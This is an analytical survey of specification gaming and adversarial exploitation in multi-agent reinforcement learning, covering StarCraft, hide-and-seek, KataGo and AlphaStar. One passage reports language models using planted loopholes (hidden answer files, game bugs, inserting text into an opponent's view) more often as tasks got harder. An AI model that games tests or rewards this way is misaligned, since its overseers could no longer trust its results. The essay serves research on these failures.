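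Dharna and colleagues mention that a patch closed the loophole but don't describe the patch. The benchmark's default reward continued to include shields. *UneVEn* (2020), a paper on how teams of agents explore, lists the change in enemy health and shields as one of the reward's main components, and the warning in *SMAClite* came three years later. The patch may therefore have reduced the gain from farming without removing the reward for regained points. Subtracting those points would remove that reward completely.

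### Letting the game's own AI fight

SMAC also offers a simpler reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Agents can't farm this reward, since only the result counts, but it gives them little guidance early in training. Jakob Foerster, another of the benchmark's designers, told Dharna and colleagues about the first experiments without the more detailed reward. Rewards were rising, and the team thought the agents were learning to fight. When the researchers looked at the battles, they saw that the agents had learned to run out of the area where the simulator let them control their units. Outside it, StarCraft's built-in AI, which Foerster calls "pretty competent", took back control and fought the battle for them.

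The built-in AI also commanded the enemy, so handing control to it would presumably have made a battle between equal armies roughly even. The expected reward would then be about 0, compared with close to −1 for an untrained team that loses nearly every time. Running out of the area was also much easier to learn than fighting. A unit only has to keep moving in one direction to leave, but to win under the agents' own control, several units have to aim at the same enemy, retreat at the right time and avoid wasting shots on a target that is about to die.

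The agents' side did win more battles with this trick, so the win rate would not have exposed it. Samvelyan and colleagues measured the win rate by pausing training every 10,000 steps and playing 32 test battles, and a team that had learned to leave would have done well in them. The reward also matched the goal of the game. The fault was in the software that connected the agents to StarCraft, which returned control to the game when a unit crossed the edge.

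The designers changed how the boundary worked so that the built-in AI could no longer step in. That AI also normally makes StarCraft units with no orders shoot back when an enemy attacks them. For the published benchmark, Samvelyan and colleagues replaced the agents' units with copies that don't shoot back without orders, so that the agents would have to discover tactics themselves. They left the enemy's units unchanged.

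Foerster and Samvelyan both helped create the benchmark, so their accounts are good evidence that the exploits happened. But they gave these accounts years later, and the main text of the 2019 paper mentions neither exploit, so there are no figures for how often the agents used them. The order of events is also unclear. Dharna and colleagues write that the agents broke out of the controlled area after the shield patch, but Foerster places the breakout in the first experiments with the win-or-lose reward, under which farming shields earned nothing. The two tricks may come from separate experiments with different rewards.

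### A tic-tac-toe move that crashed the opponents

In 1997, Risto Miikkulainen's graduate AI course at the University of Texas at Austin ended with a tournament of tic-tac-toe programs, played on an infinite board with five in a row needed to win. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) reports that most students submitted programs that searched through possible moves. One entry was a neural network produced by an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly keeps the networks that score best and makes altered copies of them.

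The network received the board as input and gave the coordinates of its move as output. Its designer used output units whose values grow exponentially so that it could choose from a wide range of coordinates, but this also allowed moves to squares extremely far away. The network evolved to open with such a move, which won many games. The other programs enlarged their stored copy of the board to include the distant square, ran out of memory and crashed, which forfeited the match.

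This could easily happen if a program stored the board as a complete square grid. A stone placed a million squares away both across and up would require a grid of about a million by a million, or 10¹² squares. At one byte per square, that is about a terabyte, far more than a student's computer had in 1997. A program that stored only the positions of the stones would have needed a few extra bytes for the same move.

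The network was the only side known to be learning, since search programs play by fixed rules. Evolution could have favoured the distant move only if some opponents crashed during the network's training games, not just in the final tournament. Lehman and colleagues don't say which programs the network trained against.

The flaw was in the rival programs, so this is partly a case of a policy that beats particular opponents. But the trick also depended on the tournament rules, which allowed moves at any distance and counted a crash as a loss. The organisers could have stopped it by requiring each move to be within, say, 100 squares of an existing stone. Lehman and colleagues report no fix.

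The evidence is weaker than for the StarCraft cases. The story comes from Miikkulainen, who ran the course and co-wrote the paper. Lehman and colleagues asked for submissions on mailing lists, chose 32 anecdotes, and describe the collection as fact-checked. But it appeared 21 years after the tournament, and they cite earlier papers on the evolutionary method rather than any record of the event. They also don't give the student's name, the number of games or how far away the moves were. The mechanism is plausible and the event very likely happened, but nobody can check the details.

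### Walls in drone pursuit and in a video game

*Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Gavin and Bronz, 2026) describes a simulation in which a team of drones carrying nets tries to catch another drone. The two sides took turns training, each for 5 billion time steps. Each side faced a collection of the other's earlier policies, with the hardest opponents appearing most often, and half of the episodes were against the opponent's latest policy.

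The drones flew in a box-shaped arena without obstacles. Any drone that left the arena or crashed into the ground received a large penalty, and the episode ended. The evader quickly learned to fly close to the walls, because the pursuers tended to stay away from them.

The published rewards suggest why the pursuers were so cautious. A catch earns each pursuer 10 points, and a pursuer that leaves the arena loses 30. If an attempt near the wall has probability p of catching the evader and probability q of carrying the pursuer out, its expected value, ignoring smaller terms, is

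10p − 30q.

The attempt is worth making only if a catch is more than three times as likely as an exit. The evader faces the same penalty for leaving, but it chooses its own path along the wall, while a pursuer has to swerve towards it. (Gavin and Bronz tuned the rewards to get the behaviour they wanted, so the values may have been different when they first saw the trick.)

Gavin and Bronz responded by adding a buffer zone along each wall and penalising only the evader for entering it, with a penalty that rises exponentially as the evader nears the wall. The arena measures 32 by 32 by 16 metres, and the evader's permitted space is 12 by 12 by 6 metres, about 5% of the volume. This removes the incentive to hug the wall, but it also gives the pursuers a much easier target. A real intruder would have no reason to stay in the middle of the airspace, and they acknowledge that the restriction affects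 the practical relevance of their results.

The simulation also gives neither side a reward when an opponent crashes or leaves the arena, so that agents learn to chase and evade rather than force each other into accidents.

NERO, a video game released in 2005, lets players train teams of robots by evolution while the game is running. Players put walls around the robots to teach them to find their way round obstacles. During development, according to Lehman and colleagues, the robots repeatedly evolved a wiggle that let them walk straight up the walls by exploiting a little-known physics bug in the Torque game engine. The developers fixed the bug, and the robots then learned to walk around the walls. The robots were training against an obstacle course laid out by a person, so training can find physics bugs even without a learning opponent.

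### Surprising play that broke no rules

Agents in competitive games also surprise researchers by playing well, which is easy to confuse with exploitation. Bansal and colleagues trained simulated humanoids and four-legged "ants" in four games: a race to opposite goals, a game in which one agent blocks the other's way, sumo wrestling, and penalty kicks. Each side trained against randomly chosen older versions of the other, because training only against the latest version had let one side get so far ahead early on that the other never recovered. The agents learned to tackle and feint, using the simulator only as its designers intended.

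The rewards in these games discourage some unattractive strategies. In the blocking game, a blocker that stops its opponent gets 1,000 points if it is standing at the end but nothing if it has fallen, so it scores more by staying upright than by throwing itself in the way. In sumo, both wrestlers lose 1,000 points for a draw, the same as for a defeat, so neither gains by avoiding the other until time runs out.

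The penalty-kick game came closest to having a loophole. A goalkeeper gets 1,000 points for keeping the ball out, even if it falls over and the kicker misses. Bansal and colleagues added 500 points for touching the ball and another 500 for still standing at the end, because they found that this made the defending look more realistic. A goalkeeper that benefits from a bad kick has done less than the designers hoped to see, but it hasn't exploited the physics or broken a rule.

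Agents can also deceive their rivals within a simulation's rules. Lehman and colleagues describe experiments with small wheeled robots that evolved to find food and avoid poison. Each robot had a blue light. In some cases, after robots had come to treat blue as a sign of food, competing robots evolved to switch on their lights at the poison. In experiments that favoured competition, the researchers expected robots to keep their lights off so as not to help their rivals, but some lit up anyway and then drove behind the food, where the others couldn't see the light. The robots on both sides were evolving, and they used only the lights and wheels the researchers had given them.

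*Learning-based Multi-agent Race Strategies in Formula 1* (Fieni, Wüthrich and colleagues, 2026) describes a legal tactic and an unwanted one. The study trained agents to choose each lap's fuel and battery use and when to change tyres, with each agent training against earlier agents from the same process. One agent learned the undercut, a familiar tactic in which a driver changes tyres before the car in front and uses the fresh tyres to get ahead. It started half a second behind, changed tyres on lap 19, passed its rival when the rival stopped on lap 22, and won by 12.82 seconds.

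Fieni and colleagues write that rewarding only the winner makes agents concentrate on interfering with each other. They used a reward that depends on the time gap between the cars on every lap, plus a bonus for winning. They report no exploit of the simulator, although their model could allow one. A car loses time in the disturbed air behind its rival only when it is between 0.2 and 1.35 seconds behind, so a car that stayed 0.1 seconds behind would, unrealistically, lose no time there.

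The goal of Core War, a programming game from 1984, is to crash the opponent's program, the same trick that won the tic-tac-toe games. Short programs called warriors share a block of memory, typically 8,000 cells, and each tries to be the last one running. A warrior can overwrite any cell, including its opponent's code. If it puts a certain instruction where the opponent is about to execute, the opponent's process stops. Standard strategies include scattering these instructions through memory and having a warrior copy itself many times.

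*Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to write and modify warriors. In each round, it searched for a new warrior that could beat all the previous winners, which stayed unchanged. The opponents therefore came from the same process as the new warrior, as in self-play against past versions. Warriors optimised against a single opponent together beat or matched 283 of 294 warriors written by people, but any one of them beat only about 28%. With more rounds, the warriors did well against a wider range of opponents, and separate runs produced warriors that behaved more alike.

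These warriors win by playing the game as intended. An environment exploit in Core War would have to use a fault in the simulator, for example by making it award a win to a warrior that had already stopped. Kumar and colleagues chose the game partly because it runs inside a closed simulator, so the warriors' attacks on each other have no effect outside it.

The exploits, including two from hide-and-seek, compare as follows.

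| Cause | Game | Trick | Were both sides learning? | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | Hide-and-seek | Hiders forced ramps out through the walls | Yes | Penalty for removing objects, in a simpler version |
| Physics | NERO | Robots wiggled up vertical walls | No, the obstacles were fixed | Developers closed the loophole |
| Boundary | Hide-and-seek | Hiders ran away behind a box | Yes | Penalty for leaving the arena |
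| Boundary | Drone pursuit | Evader flew along the walls | Yes | Buffer zone that penalises only the evader |
| Memory | Tic-tac-toe | Distant moves crashed rival programs | No, most rivals were search programs | None reported |
| Control handover | StarCraft battles | Units left the controlled area and the built-in AI took over | No, the enemy was scripted | New boundary logic |
| Scoring | StarCraft battles | Agents let shields regrow and damaged them again | No, the enemy was scripted | A patch, with no published details |

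## When is it the opponent, not the environment, that is exploited?

Some odd strategies win because of a flaw in the simulator, and others because the opponent never learned how to answer them. The two can look identical on video. If a simulated humanoid drops to the floor and its opponent falls over, the humanoid may be exploiting the contact physics, or the opponent may never have trained against an agent that was lying down.

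### Testing with a fresh opponent

One way to tell whether an agent is exploiting the environment or its opponent is to test it in the same environment against a strong opponent that had no part in the training. A hider that forces the ramps out of the arena has the same advantage over any seeker, because no seeker can climb a ramp that is gone. A trick that relies on one opponent's weakness should stop working when that opponent is replaced.

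*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) uses a stricter test of whether the opponent is being exploited, with three players. The attacker must beat its target, the target must beat a third player, and the third player must beat the attacker, so the attacker cannot simply be the best player of the three.

Testing against a fresh opponent can mislead in both directions. Box surfing is worth much less against hiders that lock their spare boxes, but it still depends on the movement rules. A fresh opponent that learned in the same way as the old one may share its weakness, so a strategy that exploits that weakness may still work. It is therefore safer to also run the earlier test of removing the suspected feature from the environment.

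### Winning by lying down

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, attacked the simulated robots that Bansal and colleagues had trained by self-play. They froze one of these robots, the victim, and trained a new agent, the adversary, to beat it. Freezing the victim turns a two-player game into an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. If T gives the probabilities of the next state, the adversary faces

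T_α(s, a) = T(s, a, a_v), with a_v drawn from π_v(s),

where s is the current state, a is the adversary's action and π_v is the victim's fixed policy. The victim has become part of the adversary's world, and a perfect solution would be the best response to it. The adversary had no access to the victim's network weights and received a reward only for the result. It trained for 20 million time steps, less than 3% of the 680 million or more that the victims had received.

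In the blocking game, a runner tries to reach a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. The adversary won 86% of episodes as the blocker, compared with 47% for a normal blocker, and it never stood up. It lay on the floor in a contorted position, and the runner fell over without any contact between them. (The adversary's reward, unlike the one Bansal and colleagues had used, counted wins from the floor.)

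To find out why the runner fell, Gleave and colleagues fixed its observation of the opponent's position at a typical starting value. The physics and the adversary stayed the same, but this masked runner won 99% of its episodes against the adversary. If the adversary had been winning through a physics bug or by getting in the way, hiding its position from the runner would not have helped. Against the normal blocker, the masked runner did worse than before, losing 78% of episodes, so seeing the opponent is normally useful.

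Blockers that moved at random or not at all beat the runner less than 1% of the time, so strange behavior alone was not enough to confuse it. In penalty kicks, goalkeepers that behaved the same way won 30% to 50% of the time, presumably because even a motionless goalkeeper wins whenever the kicker misses.

The attack was weaker where the adversary had less freedom of movement. A humanoid sumo wrestler loses if it falls, so the adversary learned to kneel in the centre of the ring. One victim fell over in 88% of its attempts to tackle the adversary. Against two other victims, the adversary won only 62% and 45% of matches, less than the best normal wrestlers did. It did much worse in sumo between four-legged ants, whose joint positions make up 15 numbers in the opponent's observation, compared with 24 for a humanoid.

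Training the runner further against the adversary cut the adversary's win rate from 87% to about 10%, but a runner trained only against the adversary forgot how to play against the normal blocker. Repeating the attack on the retrained runners produced new adversaries that won at least as often as the old one, but they did so by lying in the runner's path and tripping it. This is some progress, since obstructing the runner is closer to a blocker's intended role.

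### Beating a superhuman Go program

Bansal and colleagues' robots were clumsy by human standards, so better training might have fixed their weaknesses. Wang and colleagues therefore attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learned by self-play and combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. The amount of search is measured in visits, and with 4,096 visits per move KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players.

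The adversary trained against frozen copies of KataGo, starting with early, weak versions and moving on to stronger ones. Using 0.13% as much compute as KataGo's training, it first learned a strategy that won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search. The adversary left a few stones inside KataGo's territory and got KataGo to pass too early, then passed as well to end the game. Under the computer rules KataGo was trained on, territory that contains enemy stones does not count, so the adversary won on points.

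This case is borderline because the trick depends on the scoring rule. Human players would agree that the stray stones were dead and remove them. But the rule was well known and worked as intended, and KataGo had trained under it, so the failure was in KataGo's play. When Wang and colleagues then forbade KataGo to pass while passing could still change the result, the adversary lost all 1,000 test games.

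Training again produced a new adversary with a different attack. It lures KataGo into building a large ring of connected stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. The adversary won 97.3% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, and 72% of 50 games at ten million visits, which takes over an hour per move on good consumer hardware. KataGo's estimated chance of winning was typically above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

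This adversary loses to human amateurs, so it passes the three-player test for exploiting the opponent. Without further training, it won only 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. But one of the paper's authors, an expert Go player, learned the ring attack from the game records and used it to beat Leela Zero as well as KataGo. He beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in more than 90% of games under standard conditions, and also won after giving it a nine-stone head start. Other people have used the attack on several more programs. These other programs had the same weakness as KataGo, but the adversary was too closely fitted to KataGo to exploit it in them. Fresh opponents are therefore more informative if they learned in a different way, as human players did.

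An adversary's win rate also puts a lower limit on a policy's exploitability, which is how much better the best response to it does than perfect play would allow:

exploitability(π) = max over π′ of u(π′, π) − v.

A player's exploitability is how much more the best possible attacker would get against it than if both sides played perfectly. If perfect play would split the wins evenly, an adversary that wins 97% of its games against KataGo shows that KataGo's exploitability is at least 47 percentage points. The true figure could be higher, because a better adversary might exist.

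### Attempts to defend KataGo

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which the ring attack was under way. The May 2023 network, playing without search, beat the original adversary in 94.1% of 2,000 games, according to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it began to win again.

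Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this defence and two other defences. In one, KataGo and an adversary took turns training for nine rounds. KataGo played 18% of its games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself. In the other, they replaced the convolutional network, which builds up its picture of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. They trained this program from scratch to the level of top human players.

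Wang and colleagues measured the first result below, and Tseng and colleagues the others.

| Defence | Attack | Attacker's win rate | Program's visits per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeded positions, May 2023 network | Ring | 47% | 4,096 |
| Seeded positions, December 2023 network | "Gift" of two stones | 91% | 512 |
| Seeded positions, December 2023 network | Ring | 65% | 4,096 |
| Seeded positions, May 2024 network | Larger ring | 56% | 65,536 |
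| Nine rounds of alternating training | Ring, from the last adversary in the series | 42% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of alternating training | Ring, from a newly trained adversary | 81% | 512 |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 78% | 65,536 |

The defences made attacks harder. The newly trained adversary in the sixth row won only 4% of games when the program searched 4,096 visits. After each round of alternating training, KataGo also beat the adversary it had just trained against in more than 95% of games at 256 visits. But it did not learn to defend against rings in general. The rings varied in size, location and the stones inside them, and each variation beat KataGo again, though these differences matter little to a human defender. Finding new attacks also took 18 times as much compute as defending against them, which limited how many KataGo could train on.

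The vision transformer result makes it unlikely that convolutional networks are the cause, and Tseng and colleagues suggest self-play as the likely remaining one. The mechanism may be that ring-shaped groups are so rare in self-play that the network has too little data to learn them well, as KataGo's developer proposed in a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of these experiments. This gap can persist because a copy that can't attack a ring never exploits the other copy's rings. A commenter on *Go has been un-solved*, a discussion of the attacks, reported that seeding a few tenths of a percent of games with rings changed many of KataGo's predictions dramatically within two months.

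### Overfitting to a training partner

A gap can also appear during training, after an agent has learned to play reasonably well. In *Territory Paint Wars*, Singh (2026) trained two agents against each other on a 10 by 10 grid. Each agent paints the tile it stands on and can lock a tile to stop its opponent from repainting it. The agent with more tiles after 250 steps wins.

After 8,000 episodes, one of the agents won 73.5% of games against an opponent that moved at random. After 12,000, it won only 21.6%, far worse than another random player would do, though its win rate against its training partner stayed near 50%. Singh calls this competitive overfitting, in which each agent adapts so closely to the other's habits that it can no longer play well against anyone else.

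Self-play win rates can't reveal this kind of collapse. Let W(π, π′) be the probability that policy π beats π′, counting a draw as half a win. In a game with the same rules for both sides,

W(π, π) = ½

for every policy, whether it is a champion or a beginner. Singh's agents had separate networks, so their win rate could move away from one half, but they adapted at about the same rate and it stayed close. The training reward has the same limitation. A habit that loses to random play costs an agent nothing if its partner never plays that way.

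Singh describes the result as a Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies where neither player can gain by changing only its own. That can't be right if winning is the measure, because in a symmetric game where one side's win is the other's loss, an equilibrium policy wins at least half its games against any opponent, even a random one, counting draws as half.

To remedy this, Singh replaced the partner with a random player in 20% of training episodes. Over ten training runs, the agents then won 77.1% of games on average against a random opponent, with individual runs between 55.7% and 93.9%. Because they had trained against the same kind of opponent, this doesn't show that they became better against anyone else. The collapse was observed in a single run of one small game, so it clearly shows that a self-play win rate can hide such a failure, but it is weak evidence of how often this happens.

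### AlphaStar's exploiters

DeepMind trained AlphaStar, its StarCraft II program, partly by having agents search for weaknesses in their opponents' play. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin et al.) describes a league of three kinds of agent, all of which start from a policy that imitates human players.

- **Main agents** are the ones DeepMind wanted to make strong. They play 35% of their games against current main agents, 50% against all past members of the league, and 15% against past main agents they can no longer beat and past main exploiters.
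- **Main exploiters** play against the main agents and look for weaknesses in them. Once one beats all three main agents in more than 70% of games, or runs out of time, the system saves a frozen copy in the league and resets the exploiter to the imitation policy.
- **League exploiters** play against all past members of the league, to find strategies that no one in it can beat. They have a 25% chance of a reset each time the system saves a copy.

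When main agents play past members, they mostly face the ones they struggle to beat. An agent with probability x of beating a given opponent faces it with probability proportional to (1 − x)^p, where p is a positive constant. With p = 2, an opponent it beats half the time comes up 25 times as often as one it beats 90% of the time. If all past opponents were equally likely, the agent could never learn to counter a rare strategy that beats it and still have a high average win rate.

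The exploiters don't need to be good all-round players. Among league members that played Protoss, one of the game's three races, DeepMind found about 3 million rock-paper-scissors cycles that included an exploiter, but only about 200 among main agents alone.

To measure what the exploiters contributed, DeepMind trained smaller leagues on one map with only Protoss players. With main agents alone, their Elo rating was 1,540. Adding main exploiters raised it to 1,693, and adding league exploiters as well raised it to 1,824. The exploiters had a larger effect on exploitability, measured by how well a whole league does against another when each uses its least exploitable mix of players. This measure rose from 6% to 35% and then 62%.

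A separate test, run without exploiters, compared ways of choosing opponents. Pure self-play reached nearly the same Elo rating as a mixture of self-play and past opponents (1,519 versus 1,540). But its lowest win rate against any of its own past versions averaged 46%, compared with 71% for the mixture, so an agent can have a good rating despite having forgotten earlier skills.

In the full league, the main exploiters became less successful over time, which suggests that the main agents grew harder to exploit, though how hard is uncertain. DeepMind tested AlphaStar, with its action rate capped, under anonymous accounts against players on the game's public server. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that these matches don't measure how well it would perform against people who could play it repeatedly and study how it plays.

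More recent results suggest that a league reduces such gaps without closing them. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares several training methods in a two-player game, including league training and PSRO, which also trains new policies against a population of old ones. League training and PSRO both made policies harder to exploit than training a single player did. But when a new agent was trained against each frozen policy, it eventually won more than half its games.

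## Does competition between learning agents make loopholes more likely to be found?

Competition probably helps agents find some loopholes, because a good defence can leave an odd strategy as the only one that works. But opponents also learn to counter odd strategies, agents with no opponent find plenty of exploits, and competitive training often runs for so long that very unlikely events become likely. The published experiments don't separate these effects well.

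### How a defence can make an exploit worthwhile

In a simplified hide-and-seek game, the seekers have three strategies and the hiders have four. Each invented number below is the fraction of scored time steps in which the seekers see a hider.

| Seekers | Hiders run | Hiders build a fort | Fort, ramps locked | Fort, ramps and boxes locked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chase | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.2 |
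| Use a ramp | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.15 | 0.2 |
| Surf on a box | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

Locking objects leaves hiders less time to build the fort, so chasing works slightly better in the last two columns than against a plain fort.

The highest number in each column is the seekers' best response. Against hiders that run, it is chasing. Against a fort, it is using a ramp, which gives 0.7 compared with 0.6 for surfing. Once the hiders lock the ramps, using a ramp gives only 0.15 and surfing is best by a wide margin. When the hiders lock the boxes too, all three strategies do equally badly. Surfing is therefore the best response only when the hiders lock the ramps but not the boxes, and the seekers face that situation because the hiders learned to defend against ramps.

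A seeker that sees a hider for a fraction p of the 144 scored steps earns 144(2p − 1) points. Against a plain fort, using a ramp earns about 58 points and surfing about 29. Against locked ramps, surfing still earns about 29 points, but using a ramp earns about −101. If a seeker that has mastered ramps happens to surf against a plain fort, it earns less than the value function predicted, and training makes surfing rarer. If it happens to surf against locked ramps, it earns about 130 points more than predicted, and training makes surfing more common.

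The hiders don't have to lock the ramps every time. If they do so in a share x of episodes and otherwise build a plain fort, ramp use gives

0.7(1 − x) + 0.15x = 0.7 − 0.55x,

which is below 0.6 when x is more than 2/11. With these numbers, surfing becomes the best response once hiders lock the ramps in about 18% of episodes.

A seeker trained alone against scripted hiders could face the same situation only if someone wrote a script in which the hiders lock the ramps. A designer would have had little reason to write one, because Baker and colleagues thought that seekers had no answer to locked ramps, and the game would have looked unwinnable for the seekers. Against scripted hiders that only built forts, the seekers would have learned to use ramps and had no reason to go further. Competition produced an opponent that the researchers would probably not have thought of.

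This argument should apply to most zero-sum games. An agent that trains without an opponent can keep using the intended solution, and if that solution already scores close to the maximum, an exploit can raise the score only slightly. An opponent has an incentive to make the intended solutions fail, whether it plays in the same world or chooses the levels the agent must solve.

Language models provide some indirect support for this. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) planted loopholes in text versions of games such as Wordle and the Tower of Hanoi, and automatically recorded when models used them. The loopholes included a hidden file with the answer and a bug in the game's source code, which the model could read. Across most of the five models and three games in this experiment, the models used the loopholes more often as the games got harder, for example when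 Wordle allowed fewer guesses. If an opponent's defence works like added difficulty, it should have a similar effect. But these models had finished training, so the experiment measures how often they use an available shortcut, not how often training discovers one.

Roth and colleagues also tested two-player games, in which a model could read its opponent's instructions or insert text into what the opponent saw. They told some models that their opponent was very weak and others that it was very capable or cutting-edge. For most models, this changed the rate of cheating by less than one standard error. The actual opponent was the same model in every case, so the test shows only the effect of what a model is told about its opponent, not what happens when the intended way of winning stops working.

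### Opponents also close loopholes

The main counterargument is that competition can also make a loophole useless. When the hiders lock the boxes as well as the ramps, surfing is no better than chasing (last column of the table). The real hiders learned to do this about 80 million episodes after surfing appeared, without help from the researchers. A single agent that finds a loophole in a fixed environment faces no such pressure to stop using it.

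The defence doesn't make surfing disappear altogether, however. Suppose the seekers surf in a share s of episodes and otherwise chase or use ramps. Hiders that lock only the ramps are then in view for

0.15(1 − s) + 0.6s = 0.15 + 0.45s

of the time, compared with 0.2 if they also lock the boxes. Locking the boxes is worthwhile only if s is above 1/9. If the seekers surf less often than that, the hiders do better by leaving the boxes alone, and surfing starts to pay again. In this simplified game, then, the exploit would remain in use at a low rate, or come and go, for as long as training continued.

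Competition tends to remove only the exploits that an opponent can counter within the rules of the game. The hiders could stop surfing because they could lock objects in place. Seekers could not bring back a ramp that the hiders had forced through the arena's wall, and they could do little about a hider that ran away across an endless floor behind a box. OpenAI had to deal with these cases itself.

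Competition may also narrow what agents try. Singh's two agents became so specialised against each other that they played badly against a random opponent. Such agents see only the situations that their usual opponent's habits lead to, so they are unlikely to find a fault elsewhere in the environment.

### Exploits found without an opponent

Agents can find exploits without a learning opponent. The StarCraft units that handed control back to the game's built-in AI were fighting a scripted enemy, and the robots in NERO that walked up walls were training on an obstacle course.

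Dharna and colleagues collected several cases in which there was no opponent. In one, researchers trained a simulated humanoid to move forward in as many ways as possible and classified its gaits by how much of the time each foot touched the ground. The simulation normally ends an episode when the robot's torso drops too low, but the researchers removed this rule to see what would happen. They had assumed that every gait would need a foot on the ground at least some of the time, but the robot fell over at once and learned to push itself along on its hips, with its feet hardly touching the floor.

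The cause here is similar to the one in hide-and-seek, although the robot had no opponent. The training method rewarded gaits that differed from those it had already collected, so ordinary walking soon earned no further reward. Rewarding variety can make the intended solution insufficient, as an opponent's defence does.

In another case, an agent found a loophole without a learning opponent or a demand for variety. David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained a neural network to imitate the video game Doom, then trained an agent to dodge fireballs inside the imitation. In early experiments, the agent found a way of moving that kept the monsters from firing at all in some episodes. When a fireball did begin to form, the agent could make it vanish by moving in a certain way. The real game doesn't behave like this. The imitation was inaccurate in situations unlike those it had learned from, and training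 led the agent to those situations because they scored well.

These cases show that agents can find loopholes without competition, but they can't show how much more likely competition makes it. Dharna and colleagues chose their 26 anecdotes because they were surprising, and nobody collects the many training runs in which nothing odd happened. Comparing the number of competitive and non-competitive cases among the anecdotes would mostly measure which cases researchers choose to report.

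### How much the number of episodes explains

The hide-and-seek agents played nearly 500 million games, and a very unlikely event can be expected to happen in so many. If a trick has probability p of happening by chance in any one episode, the probability that it happens at least once in n episodes is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ ≈ 1 − e^(−pn).

A trick with a 1 in 100 million chance of appearing in each episode would have a 22% chance of appearing within 25 million episodes (pn = 0.25), when the hiders had just learned to build forts. Within 380 million episodes (pn = 3.8), when the seekers learned to surf, the chance would be 98%. The longer run would be over four times as likely to contain the trick, even if the trick were just as hard to find at the end as at the start.

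One success may not be enough for the agents to learn the exploit, since a single good episode has only a small effect on the network. The number of episodes matters even more if the agents must succeed several times. If they need at least three successes, the chance of reaching that number is 0.2% after 25 million episodes and 73% after 380 million.

However, the calculation assumes that p stays the same throughout training, and competition can change it. To surf, a seeker has to climb a ramp, step onto a box, grab it and push. Suppose that an untrained seeker climbs a ramp in 1 episode out of 1,000, and one that has learned to use ramps does so in half of its episodes. If everything else is equal, the trained seeker is 500 times as likely to surf by accident. If its chance of surfing is 1 in 100 million per episode, the untrained seeker's is 1 in 50 billion. Over the first 25 million episodes,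 the chance that surfing appears at least once would then be 22% at the trained seeker's rate and 0.05% at the untrained seeker's. The seekers learned to use ramps because the hiders had built forts, so in this respect competition made surfing more likely to be found in each episode.

Competition can also affect how long training runs. Researchers who train a single agent usually stop when its reward levels off, but in self-play a level reward doesn't mean that learning has stopped. Surfing appeared about 270 million episodes after the fourth stage, which Baker and colleagues had expected to be the last, so they would have missed it if they had stopped training there.

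### Scale and randomisation in the 2019 study

In one of several training variations that bear on this question, Baker and colleagues changed the batch size, the amount of experience that goes into each small update of the network. With the standard batch of 64,000 chunks of ten consecutive time steps, the agents took 132.3 million episodes and 34 hours to reach the fourth stage, ramp defence. With smaller batches, down to 32,000, they needed roughly the same number of episodes but more hours. With batches of 16,000 and 8,000, they never reached that stage.

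The paper describes these two settings as having "never converged". OpenAI's post more carefully reports that the agents did not reach the fourth stage in the allotted number of episodes, so they might have reached it later. Noise is a likely explanation for the failure, since a smaller batch gives a rougher estimate of which actions helped, and moving a ramp out of the way helps only in episodes where a seeker would have used it.

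The agents competed in the same way in all of these runs, so competition alone wasn't enough to produce the later stages. Seekers have little reason to surf until the hiders lock the ramps, so a run that never reaches ramp defence is unlikely to reach surfing. Training with the same computing budget also never got beyond the third stage, ramp use, when the value function received only the agents' own observations. Giving each agent locks that its teammates couldn't open, or changing the minimum number of elongated boxes, could greatly increase the number of episodes needed.

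The tests with less randomisation also kept the batch size and competitive rules the same, but fewer stages appeared once the walls were removed. In two of those settings, the hiders ran around behind a box. In the most restricted setting, Baker and colleagues also fixed the starting positions. They report two stages there and do not mention moving shields. Whether an unintended strategy appeared, and which one, depended on the environment.

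Surfing works in almost any layout that has a ramp and a loose box, so randomising the layout doesn't discourage it as it might discourage a trick that works in only one layout. Randomisation may even help agents to find surfing. When objects start in random places, a box will sometimes lie next to a ramp, and a seeker that climbs the ramp in one of those episodes is close to discovering surfing. Baker and colleagues say that randomisation helped the stages to emerge, but they don't test this explanation.

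Only one of the six stages, surfing, is an exploit. Two other tricks, forcing ramps through walls and launching from ramps, don't appear as stages, so the number of stages isn't a count of exploits. Baker and colleagues don't say how many runs these other tricks appeared in, or how often the agents used them. Their main curves come from three training runs. Even if a strategy appears in all three, its true rate could be as low as 37%, because a strategy with that rate would still appear in all three about 5% of the time.

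### Agents driven by curiosity

The nearest thing in the 2019 study to a comparison with no competition is a set of agents rewarded for curiosity. These agents had no one to hide from or look for. They explored an arena with movable boxes and received a reward of

0.1 / √N(S)

for reaching a state S, where N(S) is the number of times they had been there before (counting the current visit). The first visit to a state earns 0.1 and the hundredth earns 0.01, so the agents gain by going somewhere new.

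The result depended on what counted as a state. Baker and colleagues tried three descriptions with this method:

- the positions of the boxes on the floor, with one agent
- the positions, rotations and velocities of the boxes, with one agent
- everything that a hide-and-seek agent can observe, with one to three agents

With the first description, the agents moved around a lot and pushed the boxes to many different places. With the other two, the agents moved less, and the boxes moved much less.

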